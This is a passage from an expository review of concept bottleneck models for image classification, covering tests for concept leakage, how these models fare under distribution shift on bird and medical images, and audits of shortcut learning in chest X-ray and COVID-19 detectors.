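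Boggust and colleagues applied this to a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Most of the network's mistakes crossed the boundaries of the human hierarchy, and it seemed to group things by visual properties such as color. The method is of little use for answers the model gives with full confidence, because they leave no uncertainty to analyze. The hierarchy may also be a poor standard. For one image, the model divided its probability between shark, whale and dolphin, which people might well confuse, but the hierarchy puts them in different groups.

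### How a score can carry more than its concept

Using concept accuracy or weight signs to measure agreement assumes that a score named "bone spur" represents bone spurs. Leakage can make this false even if every concept prediction is correct, because the concept may be a yes or no while the score is usually a number between 0 and 1, which can carry other information.

Suppose that severity grades of 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally common, and that bone spurs are present only in grades 2 and 3. A person who knows only whether a knee has spurs can do no better than guess 2.5 if it does and 0.5 if it doesn't, for a typical error of half a grade. Now suppose that joint training produces spur scores of 0.05, 0.25, 0.75 and 0.95 for the four grades. Every score is correct when rounded to yes or no, so concept accuracy is 100%. But the second half of the model can work out the exact grade from the unrounded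 score, so its error falls to zero. A doctor who sees "bone spur: 0.75" would probably take it as moderate confidence that there is a spur, when it stands for grade 2.

Joint training can lead a concept detector to encode more than its named concept, because the error on the answer also changes the detector. Margeloiu and colleagues tested for this in 2021 by training knee models to predict severity from one concept each. For comparison, they also predicted severity from the radiologists' true grade for that concept. Across the ten concepts, the typical error was 0.59 to 0.80 with the true grade and 0.44 to 0.50 with the jointly trained models. A model that used only the named concept should not have beaten the true grade by so much. Independently trained models, whose detectors never learn from the severity labels, had errors of 0.58 to 0.79.

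This shows that a concept score can leak, but not how much it leaks in a normal CBM. When a model has only one concept, training strongly favors passing extra information through it. With all ten concepts, the true grades gave an error of 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the joint model, so leakage would have done little to reduce the error of a model that detected the concepts well.

Margeloiu and colleagues also compared each concept's importance to the joint bird model with its importance to a model that received the true concepts. Importance in the joint model explained only 24% of the variation in importance in the other model. More generally, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that training a score to predict a concept doesn't stop the score from carrying other information.

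### Three tests for leakage

If two models leak, they will probably encode the extra information differently. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use this to test for leakage. They train several CBMs from different random seeds, then connect the concept detector of one to the second half of another. If the scores mean the same thing in both models, the swap should reduce accuracy only slightly.

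On CUB, it cost almost nothing. Five jointly trained models identified 70.7% of birds correctly with their own detectors and 70.2% with each other's. On an artificial task with colored shapes, the result depended on λ, the weight of the concept labels in training:

| λ | Accuracy with own detector | Accuracy after swapping | Concept scores that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% |
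| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% |

Chance accuracy is 20% on the five-class task and 50% for a yes-or-no concept. With a low λ, the models solved the task almost perfectly using concept scores that were nearly unrelated to their names, and ordinary accuracy did not reveal this. Training one detector with five different second halves at once made a private code less useful and raised accuracy after swapping from 26.1% to 48.6% at a λ of 0.1.

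A swap can reveal a code that is private to one model, but not a shortcut that all the models share. This matters for CUB, where every species has its own fixed list of concepts. If each detector recognized the species and then reported that species' list, all the detectors would agree and swapping them would not reduce performance.

Park's test removes the concepts' meaning by shuffling their labels between training images, so that a photograph of a cat might get the concepts of a truck, and then retraining the model. If a model depends on what its concepts mean, its accuracy should fall to chance, which is 1% on CIFAR-100. A CBM that passes only yes-or-no concept values to its second half did fall to 1%. A "label-free" CBM scored 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels (64.8%). Label-free CBMs get their concept scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image,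 and pass on the full numerical scores. Park had to turn off a filter that normally removes concepts the model can't learn, because it would have removed all of them. The result therefore shows how much these scores can leak, but the filter in the published method would have caught this failure.

Correcting the concepts gave similar results. When Park replaced all the predicted concepts with the reference labels, the yes-or-no model's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 75.1%. The label-free model's accuracy fell from 64.8% to 61.2% after 50 of its 892 concepts were corrected. These reference labels also came from CLIP, not from people.

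The third test gives a bottleneck random words as concepts. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this on CUB with an existing method that uses an object detector to label images automatically. The method looks for each concept only in images of the species it has been assigned to, so a random word assigned only to cardinals is in effect another label for cardinals. With random words, the model matched an ordinary network's accuracy of about 77% while using only one or two concepts per prediction.

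When De Santis and colleagues looked for every concept in every image instead, accuracy dropped for both real concepts and random words. In their own method, real concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when three to five concepts accounted for 95% of a prediction. With ten or more, accuracy was about equal. The final layer can reconstruct the network's original activations from a large set of scores, whichever words the scores are named after. A CBM's accuracy is therefore evidence for its concepts only to the extent that it exceeds the accuracy of the same model with random words.

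### Recognizing the bird instead of the concept

Even a CBM with no private code may detect its concepts from the wrong evidence. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 38,400 artificial images of birds, each with one attribute changed, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown instead of a blue one. An image generator follows such a request poorly because the blue jays in its training data have blue crowns. The researchers therefore generated a picture of a blue jay alongside one of a bird that can have a yellow crown, keeping the two similar during the early steps. Another model and human reviewers then filtered out failures. People picked the new attribute correctly 94.0% of the time.

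The CBMs did much worse. An independently trained CBM had a concept accuracy of 96.7% on ordinary CUB photographs, but it detected the new attribute in only 40.8% of the edited images and still reported the old attribute in 48.4% of them. The best model in the comparison detected the new attribute 45.7% of the time, and training on labels for individual photographs instead of whole species did not improve on that result.

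Bader and colleagues point out that these rates are below the 50% expected from coin flips, but that comparison isn't very informative because a detector that has learned that yellow crowns are rare will usually predict that they are absent. One CBM in the study predicted absence so often that it detected 0.39% of the new attributes and never detected an old one. The model that kept predicting the old attribute is stronger evidence that CBMs infer concepts from the species. The artificial style of the images might explain some of the errors, but the researchers used only species that a separate classifier had recognized in 20 out of 20 generated pictures.

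Saralajew and colleagues looked for the source of this behavior. They first trained classifiers to identify the species from the annotations of each photograph, without the photograph itself. The best classifier was right 37.5% of the time, whereas CBMs often exceed 70%. Noise in the annotations and finer visual detail could account for part of the gap. To find out how much came from evidence elsewhere in the image, the researchers restricted each concept detector to small patches and measured how well a linear probe could identify the species from the concept scores:

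| What each detector can see | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Most of the drop in species accuracy comes with the first restriction, which lowers concept accuracy by only about five points. This suggests that the unrestricted scores contain a lot of information about the rest of the bird. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the restricted detectors also use a different network architecture.

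Even with small patches, the detectors often relied on the wrong part of the bird. Saralajew and colleagues recorded the patch that produced each concept score and checked whether it was close to the body part in the concept's name. The patch was close for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the detectors often used the head to predict the color or pattern of other parts. They could do this because a bird's head is a good guide to its species, and the species determined all the labels. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still below 10% for tails and legs.

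### Leakage poisoning

In theory, experts such as doctors can make up for a bad concept detector by correcting its scores, which would be especially useful when new conditions make the detector less accurate. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) shows that leakage can spoil these corrections.

They focus on models that leak by design. When a list of concepts leaves out information that the task needs, an ordinary CBM loses accuracy, so a concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector of numbers instead of a single score. It computes two vectors from the image x, one for "present", c⁺(x), and one for "absent", c⁻(x), and mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

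concept vector = p · c⁺(x) + (1 − p) · c⁻(x).

An expert who sees the concept sets p to 1, which leaves c⁺(x). That vector still depends on the image, so it can carry leaked information. This extra information helps on familiar images, but on unfamiliar ones the vector can take values that the second half of the model was not trained on, and the answer may be wrong even after the expert has corrected every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. In their experiments, a fully corrected CEM was much less accurate on bird photographs with added noise than on clean ones. An ordinary CBM was equally accurate on both, because correcting a concept in a CBM replaces its entire score with a fixed value.

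Their solution gives each concept a fixed vector and adds an image-dependent part multiplied by 1 − H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. About 92% of the image-dependent part remains at p = 0.99, and none remains at p = 0.5. Unfamiliar images tend to produce less certain concept predictions, so the model leaks less on them. Reported accuracy after corrections is better on both familiar and shifted data. The method would protect less against a shift that left the detector confidently wrong. Some researchers defend leakage as necessary when important concepts are missing, and this design keeps it for confident concept predictions, where it is likely to help.

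The CEM's concept scores also explain little about why it predicts a particular species. When Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases.

### Which measures could support a prediction about reliability?

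Held-out concept accuracy is the easiest measure to compute, but it is a weak basis for predicting generalization. As in the earlier scanner examples, a detector can score perfectly on familiar images and still fail at a new hospital. Held-out accuracy can even rank models in the wrong order. In Bader and colleagues' comparison on CUB, a jointly trained CBM had higher concept accuracy than a CEM (96.9% versus 81.3%) but detected fewer of the changed attributes (34.3% versus 45.7%).

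A better measure would change the concept in the image, leaving everything else alone, to test whether the score follows, and separately change the score to test whether the answer follows. A model needs to pass both tests, since a CEM can partly bypass its scores and an ordinary CBM can rely entirely on scores that track the wrong thing. The first test would be harder to run on X-rays than on bird photos, where someone can recolor the bird, because it would require adding or removing a finding without altering the signs of the scanner or hospital.

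The swapping, shuffled-label and random-word tests are more useful for ruling models out than for validating them. If a model fails one, its concept names don't describe what its scores contain, and any measure of agreement that relies on those names is meaningless. Passing doesn't rule out a shortcut shared with every other model trained on the same data. For ordinary networks, which have no concept scores to edit, TCAV and mask overlap are the main options, but experiments are needed to determine whether mask overlap predicts accuracy at another hospital.

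Disagreement between concept detectors is another candidate, and it needs no labels from the new hospital. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez ran five detectors on a photograph of a groove-billed ani, a black bird, and got probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99 that its legs were gray. The model misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Across the CUB test images, uncertainty from such disagreements correlated at −0.46 with whether the prediction was correct. Those images came from the same distribution as the training data, so the experiment doesn't show whether disagreement would still signal errors after a shift, when all five detectors might make the same mistake.

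## Do concept bottleneck models hold up better when the data change?

CBMs have beaten ordinary networks mainly in tests where a shortcut, such as the background of a photograph, no longer predicts the answer and none of the model's concepts describes that shortcut. They have no consistent advantage on noisy or blurred images, and results on data from other hospitals and laboratories are mixed. Even where CBMs do better, they usually differ from the ordinary network in several ways, so their expert concepts may not be the reason.

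### Birds on new backgrounds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested their CBMs on TravelingBirds, the altered CUB photographs in which each species appears against a different type of background in testing than in training. An ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the test birds, while the three kinds of CBM misidentified between 48.2% and 49.6%. On the original photographs, the ordinary network had made fewer errors than the CBMs.

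Their explanation is that species share concepts. In training, each species has one type of background, so the background identifies the species. But many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds. A network could still infer wing color from the background, because the species determines every concept label. However, it would have to memorize which of 200 backgrounds go with black wings, and learning what black wings look like is probably easier. This explanation requires concepts that are visible on the bird, but they needn't be ones that birders use.

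The concepts only partly protected the models from the change in background. The CBMs got about 7% of the concept labels wrong on the new backgrounds, or eight of the 112 for a typical bird, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. The experiment also lacks a control. On the original photographs, Koh and colleagues trained a network that predicted the concepts and the species side by side, without computing either from the other, and it had the lowest error rate of all (16.2%). They give no result for such a network on TravelingBirds, so it's unclear whether the CBMs did better because of the bottleneck or because of the extra labels.

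*Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models* (Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2023) reports a similar test with plain colored backgrounds. Each species had its own color in 80% of the training images but 30% of the shifted test images. The ordinary network's accuracy was 86.9% on images like the training ones and 27.7% on the shifted ones. An independently trained CBM scored 81.1% and 30.9%, a jointly trained one scored 83.6% and 32.9%, and the best of the paper's new designs scored 85.8% and 36.2%. The shifted scores have margins of two to three points, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

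Across the seven CBMs in the comparison, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy have a correlation of about 0.96. Adding the ordinary network, which had the highest accuracy before the shift and the lowest after it, reduces the correlation to about 0.08. In-distribution accuracy would therefore have helped a developer choose between the CBMs, but not decide whether to use a CBM at all. Concept accuracy was no better for ranking the CBMs. The independently trained model detected more concepts correctly on the original photographs than the jointly trained one (96.6% versus 93.2%), but was slightly less accurate on the new backgrounds.

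### A model built from medical texts

Yang and colleagues tried the same idea on chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. Their model, KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), uses medical knowledge in three places.

KnoBo first builds a list of concepts by searching 5.5 million articles from PubMed, a database of medical research, for the names of the diseases. GPT-4 turns the retrieved passages into yes-or-no questions about an image, such as "Is there ground-glass opacity?" The questions must not name the disease, and each one becomes a new search query. KnoBo keeps the 150 concepts it can detect most accurately.

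To build each concept's detector, Yang and colleagues had a language model read up to 2,000 radiology reports and label whether each one implies that the concept is present. They then trained a simple classifier to predict these labels from the features that a frozen image network extracts from the matching X-rays. No comparable reports existed for skin lesions, so they had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write captions for 56,590 photographs.

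The last part is a prior, or built-in expectation, about the weights. KnoBo's answer is a weighted sum of its concept scores, and a language model decides in advance whether each concept should count for a diagnosis (+1) or against it (−1). Training minimizes the usual error on the answer plus a penalty,

L_prior = (1 / (N · N_C)) Σ |tanh(w) − s|,

where N is the number of possible answers, N_C is the number of concepts, w is a weight and s is its expected sign. The function tanh squeezes each weight into the range from −1 to 1. A weight of 2 becomes 0.96, so it adds 0.04 to the sum if the expected sign is positive and 1.96 if it's negative.

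Yang and colleagues then ran their ten reversed-confounder tests, all of which have two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%. The table gives average accuracy on each set of five tests:

| Model | X-rays, as in training | X-rays, reversed | Skin, as in training | Skin, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned transformer | 96.7% | 17.0% | 95.6% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe | 95.2% | 30.7% | 91.9% | 52.1% |
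| Concept data, no bottleneck | 86.9% | 55.1% | 88.9% | 59.1% |
| Concepts plus a side path | 95.2% | 30.6% | 92.2% | 52.0% |
| KnoBo | 89.7% | 58.8% | 86.0% | 70.5% |

KnoBo was far more accurate than the fine-tuned transformer when the link between the confounder and the diagnosis reversed, but the confounders still affected it. On X-rays, its accuracy was below chance when the confounder was the patient's age (38.8%) or body position (45.3%). Across ten datasets without a deliberate confounder, KnoBo did better than the transformer on X-rays (73.1% versus 70.2%) but worse on skin images (78.1% versus 84.3%). Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker skin results to the lack of a large set of captioned images for training the detectors.

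### What caused the improvement?

The table also includes a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the diagnosis directly from the frozen image network. It beat the fine-tuned transformer by 13.7 points on the reversed X-ray tests, so freezing most of the network helped even without concepts. Yang and colleagues suggest that a network with more trainable parameters has more capacity to fit the confounder.

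The model in the third row learned from the same concept labels as KnoBo, but used them to retrain the image network and then predicted the diagnosis from all the network's features. It reached 55.1% on the reversed X-rays, closing 38 of the 42 points between the fine-tuned transformer and KnoBo. On skin images it achieved about half of KnoBo's improvement. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on concept labels, which doesn't require a bottleneck.

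The bottleneck's additional benefit comes mostly from two tests. When the link between hospital and diagnosis was reversed in the skin images, KnoBo scored 77.5% and the model without a bottleneck scored 27.9%. On the other four skin tests, they averaged 70.5% and 66.9%. KnoBo also did better on X-rays when the link between source dataset and diagnosis was reversed (52.3% versus 31.8%), but it did worse when the link with age was reversed (38.8% versus 53.8%). This may be because a hospital's equipment leaves traces in the image that none of the 150 questions cover, whereas a patient's age affects the bones and heart, which some of the questions do cover.

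The fourth row is a hybrid that uses KnoBo's concepts but can also correct its answer using the image features directly. Its reversed accuracy was within 1.5 points of the linear probe's on all ten tests, so the concepts seem to have made little difference. This fits the earlier argument that training for accuracy favors a shortcut whenever the model has access to one. The comparison is imperfect because the hybrid got its concept scores from a version of CLIP instead of KnoBo's detectors. When Yang and colleagues gave KnoBo itself CLIP scores, its accuracy, averaged across the confounded and ordinary datasets, fell from 73.7% to 69.9% on X-rays and from 78.2% to 73.4% on skin images.

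KnoBo did better than a linear probe with the same number of features, so the narrow layer doesn't explain the result. Removing the prior on the signs of the weights lowered overall accuracy by two points on X-rays and 0.1 points on skin images. The prior made KnoBo more accurate on reversed data and less accurate on data like the training set, as expected if it stopped the weights from adapting to the confounder.

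These results don't show that experts have to endorse the concepts. Yang and colleagues made five concept lists, one from GPT-4 alone and the others from PubMed, textbooks, Wikipedia and StatPearls, a medical reference work. Two medical students rated 30 concepts from each list for relevance to diagnosis on a scale from 1 to 4. For X-rays, the PubMed list tied for the lowest rating (3.70) but gave the highest accuracy on the confounded datasets (74.3%, averaged over the training and reversed pairings). Across the five lists, the correlation between relevance and accuracy is about 0.01 for X-rays and 0.58 for skin images. Both correlations are weak evidence because there are only five lists, and the X-ray ratings range only from 3.70 to 3.87.

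In an earlier experiment, *Robust and Interpretable Medical Image Classifiers via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023), models learned to tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones. In the training data, all the normal X-rays came from young patients and all the abnormal ones from old patients. When the test data reversed the ages, a classifier that used ordinary image features scored 9.4%, while a CBM scored 50.7% with concepts from GPT-4 and 44.8% with concepts written by radiologists. When sex was the confounder, the two lists scored almost the same, 79.6% and 79.2%. A radiologist who compared the lists preferred GPT-4's for its style and broad coverage, so the radiologists' list may not have represented expert judgment best. Even the worst list in the study scored 38.5% on the age test, so having medical concepts at all mattered much more than which ones they were.

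### Three ways a bottleneck can fail

Many newer CBMs add concepts to a large network that someone else has already trained. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, describe three ways in which such a model can fail on new data:

- The concepts in the image stay the same but their scores change, for instance because the image is noisy.
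- The concepts in the image really do change, as when a bird moves from water to land, and the weights that the model learned no longer suit them.
- The list lacks a concept that the new data require, so no choice of weights would work.

The mathematics of these models shows why a bottleneck may not block a shortcut. Let φ(x) be the frozen network's features for image x, let C be a matrix with one row for each concept, and let W be the weights on the concept scores. The model's scores for the possible answers are

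f(x) = W C φ(x) + b,

where b is a constant. Since W times C is just another matrix, the model is a linear probe whose weights must be combinations of the concept rows. It can't use a shortcut that no such combination picks out, but it can use any other.

For example, suppose a network has one feature for a bird's shape and one for water. If the only concept is "webbed feet", with the row (1, 0), the model can't use the water feature. Now add "long beak", whose row is (0.8, 0.6) because most of the photographs used to define it came from the seaside. Subtracting 0.8 times the first score from the second leaves 0.6 times the water feature, so the model can now detect water even though both concepts are named after parts of a bird.

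Choi and colleagues compared a linear probe with three CBMs on several shifts. One CBM used a general-purpose list of concepts and another used a list from GPT-3. The third used directions that an algorithm had found to be useful for the task, without any human naming them. These are their accuracies on the shifted data, averaged over the classes:

| Shift | Linear probe | General concepts | GPT-3 concepts | Unnamed concepts |
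|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (new backgrounds) | 54.1% | 32.0% | 46.2% | 45.0% |
| MetaShift (new surroundings) | 80.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10-C (noise and blur) | 84.1% | 82.6% | 81.2% | 89.8% |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | 93.7% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 95.0% |

Waterbirds is similar to TravelingBirds but has only two classes, waterbirds and landbirds, shown against water or land backgrounds. All four models scored between 97% and 99% before the shift, but the CBMs then fell below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that they used the background more than the linear probe did. The concepts in TravelingBirds describe only the bird, whereas a general concept list can include grass and beaches. A model can therefore rely on a concept that anyone can recognize, such as "beach", even though it is not a good reason to classify a bird as a waterbird.

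The bottleneck with unnamed concepts was the most accurate model on the other three shifts. On CIFAR-10-C and Camelyon17, it was also the most accurate before the shift, so ordinary test accuracy would have identified it as the best model. On MetaShift, it was slightly less accurate than the other two CBMs before the shift, and agreement with human concepts doesn't explain why it was more robust.

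Choi and colleagues developed CONDA to repair the three failures. It adapts a CBM using unlabeled images from the new setting. It first shifts the concept rows so that the scores resemble those from training, then adjusts the weights, then adds new concepts. Shifting the rows helped most with noise and the new hospital, while adjusting the weights helped most with new backgrounds. CONDA raised the CBMs' accuracy on Waterbirds to between 60.7% and 62.7%.

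These repairs depend partly on models that have no bottleneck. CONDA has no true labels for the new images, so it uses the predictions of the linear probe or "zero-shot" CLIP, whichever is more confident. Zero-shot CLIP picks the class name that best matches the image. It scored 61.1% on Waterbirds by itself, about the same as the repaired CBMs. On CIFAR-10-C, where the CBM with unnamed concepts was already more accurate than both the linear probe and zero-shot CLIP, adaptation reduced the CBM's accuracy from 89.8% to 85.1%.

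### Noise, blur and broken sensors

In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) found that in three CBMs built on CLIP, concept scores changed more than raw image features when photographs were slightly grainy. One might expect the scores to change less, since a person can usually still see a bird's yellow crest in such a photograph. Two of the models, a label-free CBM and a "post-hoc" CBM, score named concepts by comparing the image with text. The third, DCBM, uses groups of similar image fragments as its concepts.

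The researchers applied ten kinds of corruption, including fog, blur, random noise and dead pixels, at five levels of severity. At the harshest level, the highest-scoring concept changed in 82 to 91% of ImageNet photographs and 89 to 100% of bird photographs, depending on the model. CLIP's own features changed much less. On ImageNet, their average cosine similarity to the features of the clean image was 0.72 (a value of 1 would mean they pointed in the same direction).

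Some of this reshuffling may be harmless, because the text-based models have 4,589 concepts on ImageNet and two near-synonyms could swap places without affecting the explanation much. But the post-hoc CBM has only 112 concepts for birds, and its top concept still changed 89% of the time. The effect was strongest in DCBM, whose scores on clean images are nearly equal. In one photograph of a cockatoo, missing pixels lowered the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. The model divides each score by its usual spread, which was only 0.00003 for this concept, so the small drop became a large one and the model identified the bird as an egret.

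A linear probe on the same CLIP features was more accurate than every CBM, on both clean images and images with a medium level of corruption:

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, corrupted | Birds, clean | Birds, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 79.7% | 56.7% | 81.4% | 59.1% |
| Label-free CBM | 75.5% | 53.2% | 75.1% | 39.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 72.0% | 49.7% | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| DCBM | 69.8% | 45.1% | 75.8% | 35.1% |

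On ImageNet, all four models lost between 22 and 25 points when the images were corrupted, so the CBMs were worse mainly because they started lower. On birds, the linear probe lost 22 points and the CBMs lost between 27 and 41, so there the bottleneck made the models more fragile.

Zhang and colleagues then tried keeping only the most stable concepts. They measured how far each concept's score moved, on average, between the clean and corrupted versions of the same training image. They removed the concepts whose scores moved most and retrained the final layer on clean images. This raised accuracy on corrupted test images by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.8 to 9.5 points on birds. Keeping the same number of concepts chosen at random always lowered it. The largest gain was DCBM's on birds, where it did best with a quarter of its concepts but remained well below the linear probe.

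This shows that the choice of concepts affects robustness, but the researchers selected them for stability rather than expert approval. In DCBM, the stable concepts tended to be large, sharp fragments showing whole objects, and the fragile ones were low-resolution slivers. An ornithologist might prefer a small detail that blur would easily hide, such as a ring around the eye.

The CBMs in that study had no human concept labels for individual images, which might have weakened their detectors. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou tested CBMs that had learned from such labels, using seven corruptions. On corrupted bird images, the ordinary network averaged 63.3% accuracy, compared with 62.3% for CBMs with independent training, 61.8% with sequential training and 63.4% with joint training. The independently trained CBM lost less accuracy than the ordinary network (14 points versus 19), but only because it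 started out less accurate. On images of cancer tissue, the ordinary network scored 38.4% and the three CBMs scored between 36.3% and 37.1%. The paper's own design, which also trains the concept detector to predict the answer directly, did better than the ordinary network on both tasks, so the improvement came from the added training signal about the answer rather than from purer concepts.

*Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) reports that a CBM's predictions changed more readily than an ordinary classifier's when an image generator added noise to its internal code for the image or altered up to ten concepts. The CBM's concept scores stayed comparatively stable, even with ten concepts altered. That may not be a strength, because if the images really showed all ten changes, accurate scores should have changed too. In that case, the CBM may have been inferring the concepts from the rest of the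 picture, as the bird models did when only a crown changed color.

### Other hospitals and laboratories

Few studies have tested medical CBMs on data from a different institution without an artificial confounder. The new hospital in Camelyon17 was an easy test for Choi and colleagues' medical version of CLIP. The linear probe was slightly more accurate there than on the original hospitals (93.7% versus 92.1%), which left little for a bottleneck to improve. The two CBMs with named concepts did slightly worse than the probe.

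Yan and colleagues built a harder test from public X-ray collections, in which the task is to tell COVID-19 from other kinds of pneumonia. In training, the other pneumonia cases came from children aged one to five in Guangzhou, so a model could do well just by recognizing a child's chest. In the test, those cases came from a different medical system. The researchers' CBM scored 62.4% in the test and an ordinary network scored 51.7%, close to chance. Two other CBMs scored 51.1% and 47.4%, so the bottleneck alone was not enough to improve on the ordinary network. As in a confounder test, only one of the two diagnoses changed its source, but the researchers did not have to split the patients artificially by age or sex.

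He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, tested CBMs on outside collections of skin and blood cell images. The skin models scored 75% to 78% on familiar data and 62% to 66% on a collection with more varied skin tones and rarer diseases. The blood cell models scored above 99% on familiar data but as low as 16.7% on cells that another laboratory had stained and photographed. These results show that CBMs can fail badly on images from a new laboratory, but the study did not test an ordinary network, so we can't tell whether CBMs fail more or less than other models.

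The study does include a rare experiment on the causal claim. *Integrating Clinical Knowledge into Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had proposed training CBMs to give more weight to the concepts that experts consider important. For blood cells, a pathologist ranked the concepts, and for skin, the ranking came from a published discussion. He and colleagues trained CBMs with and without this guidance, keeping the data and the network the same. The two blood cell collections are called Scirep and RaabinWBC, and VGG16 and ResNet34 are standard image networks:

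| Outside test set | Network | Accuracy without expert guidance | Accuracy with expert guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin | VGG16 | 65.7% | 62.1% |
| Skin | ResNet34 | 62.9% | 62.3% |
| Scirep | VGG16 | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| Scirep | ResNet34 | 80.3% | 83.0% |
| RaabinWBC | VGG16 | 75.1% | 77.2% |
| RaabinWBC | ResNet34 | 37.4% | 16.7% |

Accuracy fell in four of the six comparisons and rose in two. This is evidence against a large, dependable benefit from expert guidance, but it doesn't settle the causal question. He and colleagues report only one score per setting, so the differences could partly reflect chance in training. They also don't report how much the guidance changed which concepts the models relied on.

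Staining may explain why the guidance didn't help more. Pathologists identify a cell partly by the color of its cytoplasm, the material around its nucleus. The cytoplasm was mostly blue in the training images but pink in RaabinWBC, because the laboratories had prepared their slides differently. A detector trained on only one stain can't allow for this difference as a pathologist can.

To remedy this, He et al. look for concepts whose scores behave unusually on a few labeled images from the new laboratory. They switch off those that are unreliable for most cell types and double the scores of some that have become too weak. With four images of each cell type, this raised ResNet34's accuracy on RaabinWBC from 37.4% to 55.0%. Retraining the model on the same images raised it to 75.7%, but reduced accuracy on the original laboratory's images from 99.8% to 63.0%.

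Before any of these repairs, the VGG16 and ResNet34 models had almost identical accuracy on familiar blood cells (99.7% and 99.8%), but one was twice as accurate as the other on RaabinWBC. A hospital could not have used test accuracy to choose between them. Concept accuracy might have helped, but He and colleagues don't report it for either model.

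## What have audits of medical imaging models found?

Auditors of medical imaging models have repeatedly found that the models rely on shortcuts, such as text printed on an X-ray or the color of the lighting in a skin photograph. An auditor usually looks for image properties that change the model's output, asks specialists whether those properties are good reasons for the diagnosis, and compares their judgment with the model's accuracy on patients from elsewhere. The specialists' judgment counts as a prediction only if it comes before the accuracy test, but in the best-known cases the auditors already knew that the model had done badly on new data.

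### Pneumonia and COVID-19

Zech and colleagues did not plan their analyses in advance. They decided to test whether a network could recognize the hospital only after they had compared their pneumonia detectors across sites. These are the detectors' AUC scores at each hospital system:

| Training data | NIH | Mount Sinai | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.756 |
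| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on their pooled patients but much lower within either system. Its drop in Indiana therefore seems to reflect an inflated pooled score more than poor performance there. It had the highest score of the three networks in Indiana, though there were too few pneumonia cases to rank them reliably. The experiment with uneven pneumonia rates is better evidence that the shortcut did harm, because all four uneven training sets led to lower scores in Indiana than the even one did, although the margins of error overlap.

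That experiment tested the effect of uneven pneumonia rates, not of any single cue. Deleting the metal token probably wouldn't have solved the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital system with at least 95% certainty. A network also made no errors in telling Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department across 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

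DeGrave, Janizek and Lee audited COVID-19 detectors in 2021. Many developers had used datasets in which all the COVID-19 images came from one source and all the other images from another, so a network could succeed by recognizing the source. According to the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the three worked, networks trained on such data lost half their accuracy on images from other hospitals. To find the cause, the researchers used saliency maps, computer-generated changes to the images and manual edits, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Some saliency maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image.

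The researchers also trained networks on a second dataset, whose images all came from one region and which they expected to contain fewer shortcuts. These networks lost about as much accuracy on outside data as the first ones. Checking where the images came from would have raised doubts about the first dataset but given false reassurance about the second.

Janizek warned that a model can appear to behave well if an auditor looks at only a few X-rays. For example, if a shortcut drives 10% of a model's predictions, an auditor who examines ten random images has a 35% chance of seeing none of those cases (0.9¹⁰). With 50 images, the chance falls to about 0.5%.

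Saliency maps may also highlight a cue that the model doesn't use. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs after adding a faint watermark to some of the photographs. The watermark was on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs in one version of the training data, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third. It was a useful clue only in the first version, and networks trained on that version fell from an AUC of 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer went with dogs.

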